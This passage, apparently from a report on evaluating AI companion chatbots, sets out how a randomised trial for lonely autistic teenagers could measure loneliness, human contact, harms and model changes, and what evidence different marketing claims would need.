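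A panel of autistic teenagers could find problems like this before the trial. The researchers should include some who speak little, and should pay all the members. Han and colleagues recommend designing AI tools for autism care together with autistic people, and the same reasoning applies to choosing what a trial measures. If the panel rewrites the questions, the team must first check that the new version gives consistent scores. The team should then name one main result in advance, here the teenager's own loneliness score at six months.

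The panel could also help to decide how large a benefit is worth having. If each of the 20 statements scores from 0 to 3 and the total has a standard deviation of 12 points, an effect of 0.2 standard deviations is 2.4 points, or about two or three answers moving by one step. Teenagers may disagree about whether that is worth half an hour a day.

A companion trial should also measure contact with people. *Engagement Is Not Transfer* separates four kinds of outcome: engagement, feelings, transfer to human relationships, and changes in how the household spends its time. A trial can measure the last with time diaries and usage records, which the Qrobot researchers lacked. For one week each month, a short daily survey could record whom the teenager spent time with, for how long, and whether they enjoyed it. Online friends should count, since a boy who plays the same game with the same friend every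 night is not isolated.

The researchers need to decide beforehand what each result would mean. In the Replika trial, people who used the chatbot reported a stronger wish for company and support than the word-game group, both after one week and after two. The chatbot could have made them keener to see people, or it could have left them wanting something it couldn't give. For the teenagers, the team could say in advance that it won't call the companion a success unless it can rule out a fall of 0.2 standard deviations or more in contact with people.

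### Raters who don't know the group

The teenagers will know whether they have a companion, so their expectations can affect their loneliness scores, as can happen in robot trials. The team should tell all the families that the study compares different ways of spending free time, and record what the families expect before telling them their group.

Interviewers who don't know which group each teenager is in can provide a partial check. They would ask every teenager the same questions about the past week, such as who they ate lunch with and whether they made plans with anyone. Another researcher would remove any mention of an app from the transcripts before a blinded rater scored them. The rater can't observe loneliness directly, but if the companion group's loneliness scores improve a great deal and the interview ratings don't change, readers should suspect either that expectation improved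 the scores or that the companion makes time alone feel better without changing anything else.

### How many people?

By the rule used earlier for robot trials, a trial needs about 392 people per group to have 80 per cent power to detect an effect of 0.2. If a quarter drop out, each of the three groups has to start with 523 people, or 1,569 altogether.

| True effect (*d*) | Needed at the end, per group | Needed at the start, per group | Needed at the start, three groups |
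|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,570 | 2,093 | 6,280 |
| 0.2 | 392 | 523 | 1,569 |
| 0.3 | 174 | 233 | 698 |

An effect of 0.2 is a reasonable target. Zhao and colleagues planned their experiment to detect an effect of 0.3 and found one of 0.10. They could detect the smaller effect because they measured each person several times, which reduces the noise in the scores. Adjusting for starting scores also reduces noise. If loneliness scores at the start and at six months have a correlation of 0.7, this adjustment lets a trial with 392 people per group detect an effect of about 0.14.

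A trial with the same 392 people per group would have an 80 per cent chance of ruling out a fall in human contact of 0.2 standard deviations, if contact does not actually fall.

Making two comparisons increases the chance that at least one will look good by luck. Researchers usually deal with this by fixing the order of the tests. They first compare the companion with no app, and compare it with puzzles only if the companion does better than no app. If the true effect is 0.2 in both comparisons, the chance of passing both tests without adjusting for starting scores is only about 69 per cent. Raising that chance to 80 per cent would take about 655 people per group at the start.

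Recruiting extra people replaces the numbers lost to dropout, but it doesn't remove the bias. Suppose the quarter who leave the companion group are 0.4 standard deviations lonelier than those who stay, while the dropouts in the other groups are typical of their groups. The companion would appear to reduce loneliness by 0.1 standard deviations more than it does, which is half the effect the trial is designed to detect. Guingrich and Graziano analysed only the 85 per cent who completed their trial, as they had planned. It would be better to keep sending questionnaires to teenagers who have deleted the app, and to count them in the group they started in.

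### Six months with the companion, then a withdrawal test

Six months is much longer than companion trials have lasted so far, but it may not outlast the novelty of a companion that always has something new to talk about. If the usage records show weekly use still falling steeply at six months, the main result may be measured too early to reflect settled use.

After the six-month measurement, the researchers would randomly choose half of the companion group to give up the companion for eight weeks. Half of the puzzle group would give up its app too, since losing any daily habit can be unsettling. With 392 people left in the companion group, each half would have about 196, enough to detect a difference of about 0.28 standard deviations. Adjusting for scores just before the withdrawal would lower this to 0.2, if those scores have a correlation of 0.7 with the final scores.

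Suppose the companion had reduced loneliness at six months. If the teenagers who lose it become as lonely as those who never had it, the benefit lasts only as long as the use. That can be acceptable, as it is with glasses, but the company should then say that the companion helps "while you use it". If they stay less lonely than the group with no app, the benefit has outlasted the use. If they become less lonely than those who keep the companion, the companion may have begun to hinder those who still use it. The group with no app, which the Qrobot trial lacked, makes it possible to distinguish these results.

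The team should measure loneliness after one week as well as after eight. An average would hide the difference between a bad first week followed by recovery and eight bad weeks.

### Looking for harm and knowing when to stop

Junqueira, Zorzela and colleagues (2023), in *CONSORT Harms 2022 statement, explanation, and elaboration*, ask researchers to define harms in advance, as they do benefits. For this trial, the list might include suicidal thoughts, self-harm, lost sleep, distress when the companion is unavailable, and sexual or threatening messages from the companion. Junqueira and colleagues distinguish systematic collection (asking everyone the same questions) from waiting for people to report problems. A trial needs both, because a questionnaire can't cover a harm that nobody thought of.

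All three groups have to answer the same questions. Software should also scan the companion group's chats for signs of danger, but the puzzle group has nothing similar to scan. If the researchers included the scan's findings in the comparison between groups, the companion would look more dangerous simply because they had watched its users more closely. They should act on those findings at once and report them separately.

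Under CONSORT, researchers should also explain any rules for stopping a trial early. For example, an independent board could stop the trial if 16 or more of the first 20 serious events, such as self-harm needing treatment, occurred in the companion group rather than the puzzle group. If the companion makes no difference, the chance of this is about 0.6 per cent. The board should also be able to pause the trial after a single event if the records show that the companion encouraged a teenager to hurt himself. Researchers still have a duty to help each participant, so a trained person has to be on call day and night.

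CONSORT-AI adds a requirement that researchers report how they looked for errors by the AI, or explain why they didn't. In a companion, an error might be a cheerful reply to a message about suicide. Ko and colleagues found that only 36 per cent of reports fully met this requirement.

Even if none of the 523 teenagers given the companion had a serious event, the true rate could be as high as one in 175. Junqueira and colleagues advise against calling a treatment "safe", because the word can suggest it causes no harm. They also cite evidence that published reports left out more than half of the deaths and suicides in trials of psychiatric drugs, which is a good reason for the independent board to publish its own count.

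### What to do when the model changes

CONSORT-AI requires trial reports to state which version of the AI the researchers used and whether it changed during the trial. Only 23 per cent of the reports that Ko and colleagues examined fully met this requirement. CONSORT-AI does not cover systems that keep learning from new data, because there were no real examples in healthcare when its expert group met in January 2020.

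Identifying a companion also takes more than a version name, because its behaviour depends on the system prompt, the hidden instructions for how the model should act, and on settings such as temperature, which controls how much its answers vary. Ko and colleagues describe a simulation in which researchers repeatedly gave the same model the same four emergency cases. The model's leading diagnosis was right every time at the lowest temperature and 89 per cent of the time at a higher one. Only 27 per cent of the reports included the system prompt.

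The simplest plan is to freeze the model, prompt and settings for the whole trial, and allow only urgent safety fixes. If the company rents its model from another firm, it needs a contract that keeps the trial version available. The researchers should also send the companion the same few hundred test messages every week and compare the answers, since the company may not know that its supplier has changed something.

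A frozen version of the companion may be obsolete by the time the results appear, so researchers could instead let it change as it would for any customer. Randomisation would still keep the comparison between groups fair, but the result would describe the product over a certain period rather than any particular version. To learn whether an update mattered, the researchers could enrol people gradually, so that the update reaches some in their second week and others in their twentieth. Keeping a random half of the companion group on the old version would be even better.

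After the trial, somebody has to decide when its evidence is out of date. The British health-guidance body NICE offers a starting point in its *Evidence standards framework for digital health technologies* (2018, updated 2022). The framework asks the company and the evaluator to agree on how they will track changes in performance and whom they will tell, and it calls for a new evaluation if a product's purpose changes. A companion that starts to express romantic feelings needs a new trial, even if the company still calls it the same product, but one that only gets better at remembering birthdays probably doesn't.

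### Would such a trial cost too much or take too long?

Guingrich and Graziano paid participants a base of $110 each. At that rate, paying 1,569 teenagers would cost about $173,000. Interviewers, clinicians on call and the independent board would cost a good deal more. A company with millions of subscribers can afford this, but a charity with a promising companion for autistic teenagers probably can't. The charity could ask a public funder for help, or make a more modest claim until it has the money.

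Recruiting the participants may be harder than paying them. Zhao and colleagues screened 7,900 people to enrol 625. At that rate, a team would have to screen almost 20,000 teenagers, and lonely autistic teenagers may be difficult to reach. Schools, clinics and autism organisations in several countries would have to take part.

The trial would take about eight months for each participant, plus the time to recruit them. That is slow for the AI industry but faster than DREAM's clinic trial, which took more than eight years. Zhao and colleagues enrolled their first participants in May 2026 and reported their results in November. A company worried that its results will become obsolete could keep the trial running and randomise a few new users every month as the product changes.

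A cheap product that reaches many people may be worthwhile even if its effect is small. Han and colleagues make a similar argument about AI tools for identifying autism, which could be valuable where specialists are scarce, even if their accuracy is modest. But such a product needs a larger trial, because an effect of 0.1 is hard to distinguish from zero, and a product with no effect isn't worthwhile however many people use it.

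### Is it fair to withhold or remove a companion?

A trial can fairly leave some lonely teenagers without a companion for six months, because companions are not a proven treatment for loneliness and nobody knows whether that group is missing a benefit or avoiding a harm. Anyone who becomes seriously distressed should get help straight away, whichever group they are in.

Taking a companion away is harder to defend, because a teenager may have come to rely on it by then. Meng and colleagues limited this risk by accepting only recent users of Qrobot, but that leaves out the most attached users, who have the most to lose. In a six-month trial, the researchers could tell participants at the start that some will have to stop, reduce access gradually over two weeks, and give the companion back to anyone who asks for it. The number who ask is also a useful measure of dependence. Paying teenagers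 large sums to stay away would be a mistake, because the money could persuade an unhappy child to keep quiet.

Users can lose an AI companion whether or not researchers study its removal, as the closure of Embodied showed. Researchers could at least use a trial to learn how to end such a relationship gently.

### Do adults need proof for something they enjoy?

An adult who likes talking to an AI companion needs no more justification than one who likes reading crime novels. Suppose an autistic woman of 40 talks to her companion every evening, sees few people and is content. A researcher who counts her limited social contact as a bad outcome is imposing a goal she hasn't chosen.

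But she can judge only whether she enjoys the conversations. She can't tell whether she is less lonely than she would have been without them, which is what a company claims when it says its product reduces loneliness. The company is asking her to trust a claim she can't check, so it should have to prove that claim, but she should be free to use the product without such proof.

| Claim | Reasonable evidence |
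|---|---|
| People enjoy talking to it | A survey that includes people who stopped using it |
| It can cheer you up on a bad evening | A short randomised experiment against another pastime |
| It reduces loneliness | A randomised trial lasting months, with measures of human contact |
| It treats depression | Randomised trials against current treatment, with clinical supervision |

NICE also asks for stronger evidence when the potential risk is higher. For a product that treats a condition, it wants at least one high-quality study of the product's effects, preferably a randomised trial, and a comparison with the care patients normally get. It asks for less from products that only offer general health information. A companion doesn't fit neatly into either category, because it holds personal conversations rather than just giving information, but loneliness is not a diagnosis. The framework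 is voluntary and applies to products that health and care services might buy, so it doesn't cover an app that a teenager downloads at home. VODG's *Developing Evidence for Digital Technologies in Adult Social Care* (2026) reports that the British health department and NICE will develop an evidence framework for social care technology.

Risk depends on the user as well as on the claim. NICE asks for safeguarding measures when a product is meant for children or adults at risk, even if it doesn't treat anything. The same should apply to companions. A company that sells a companion to teenagers purely as entertainment doesn't need to prove that it reduces loneliness, but it does need to look for harm, because a 14-year-old who mentions suicide to a chatbot is in the same danger however the product was advertised.
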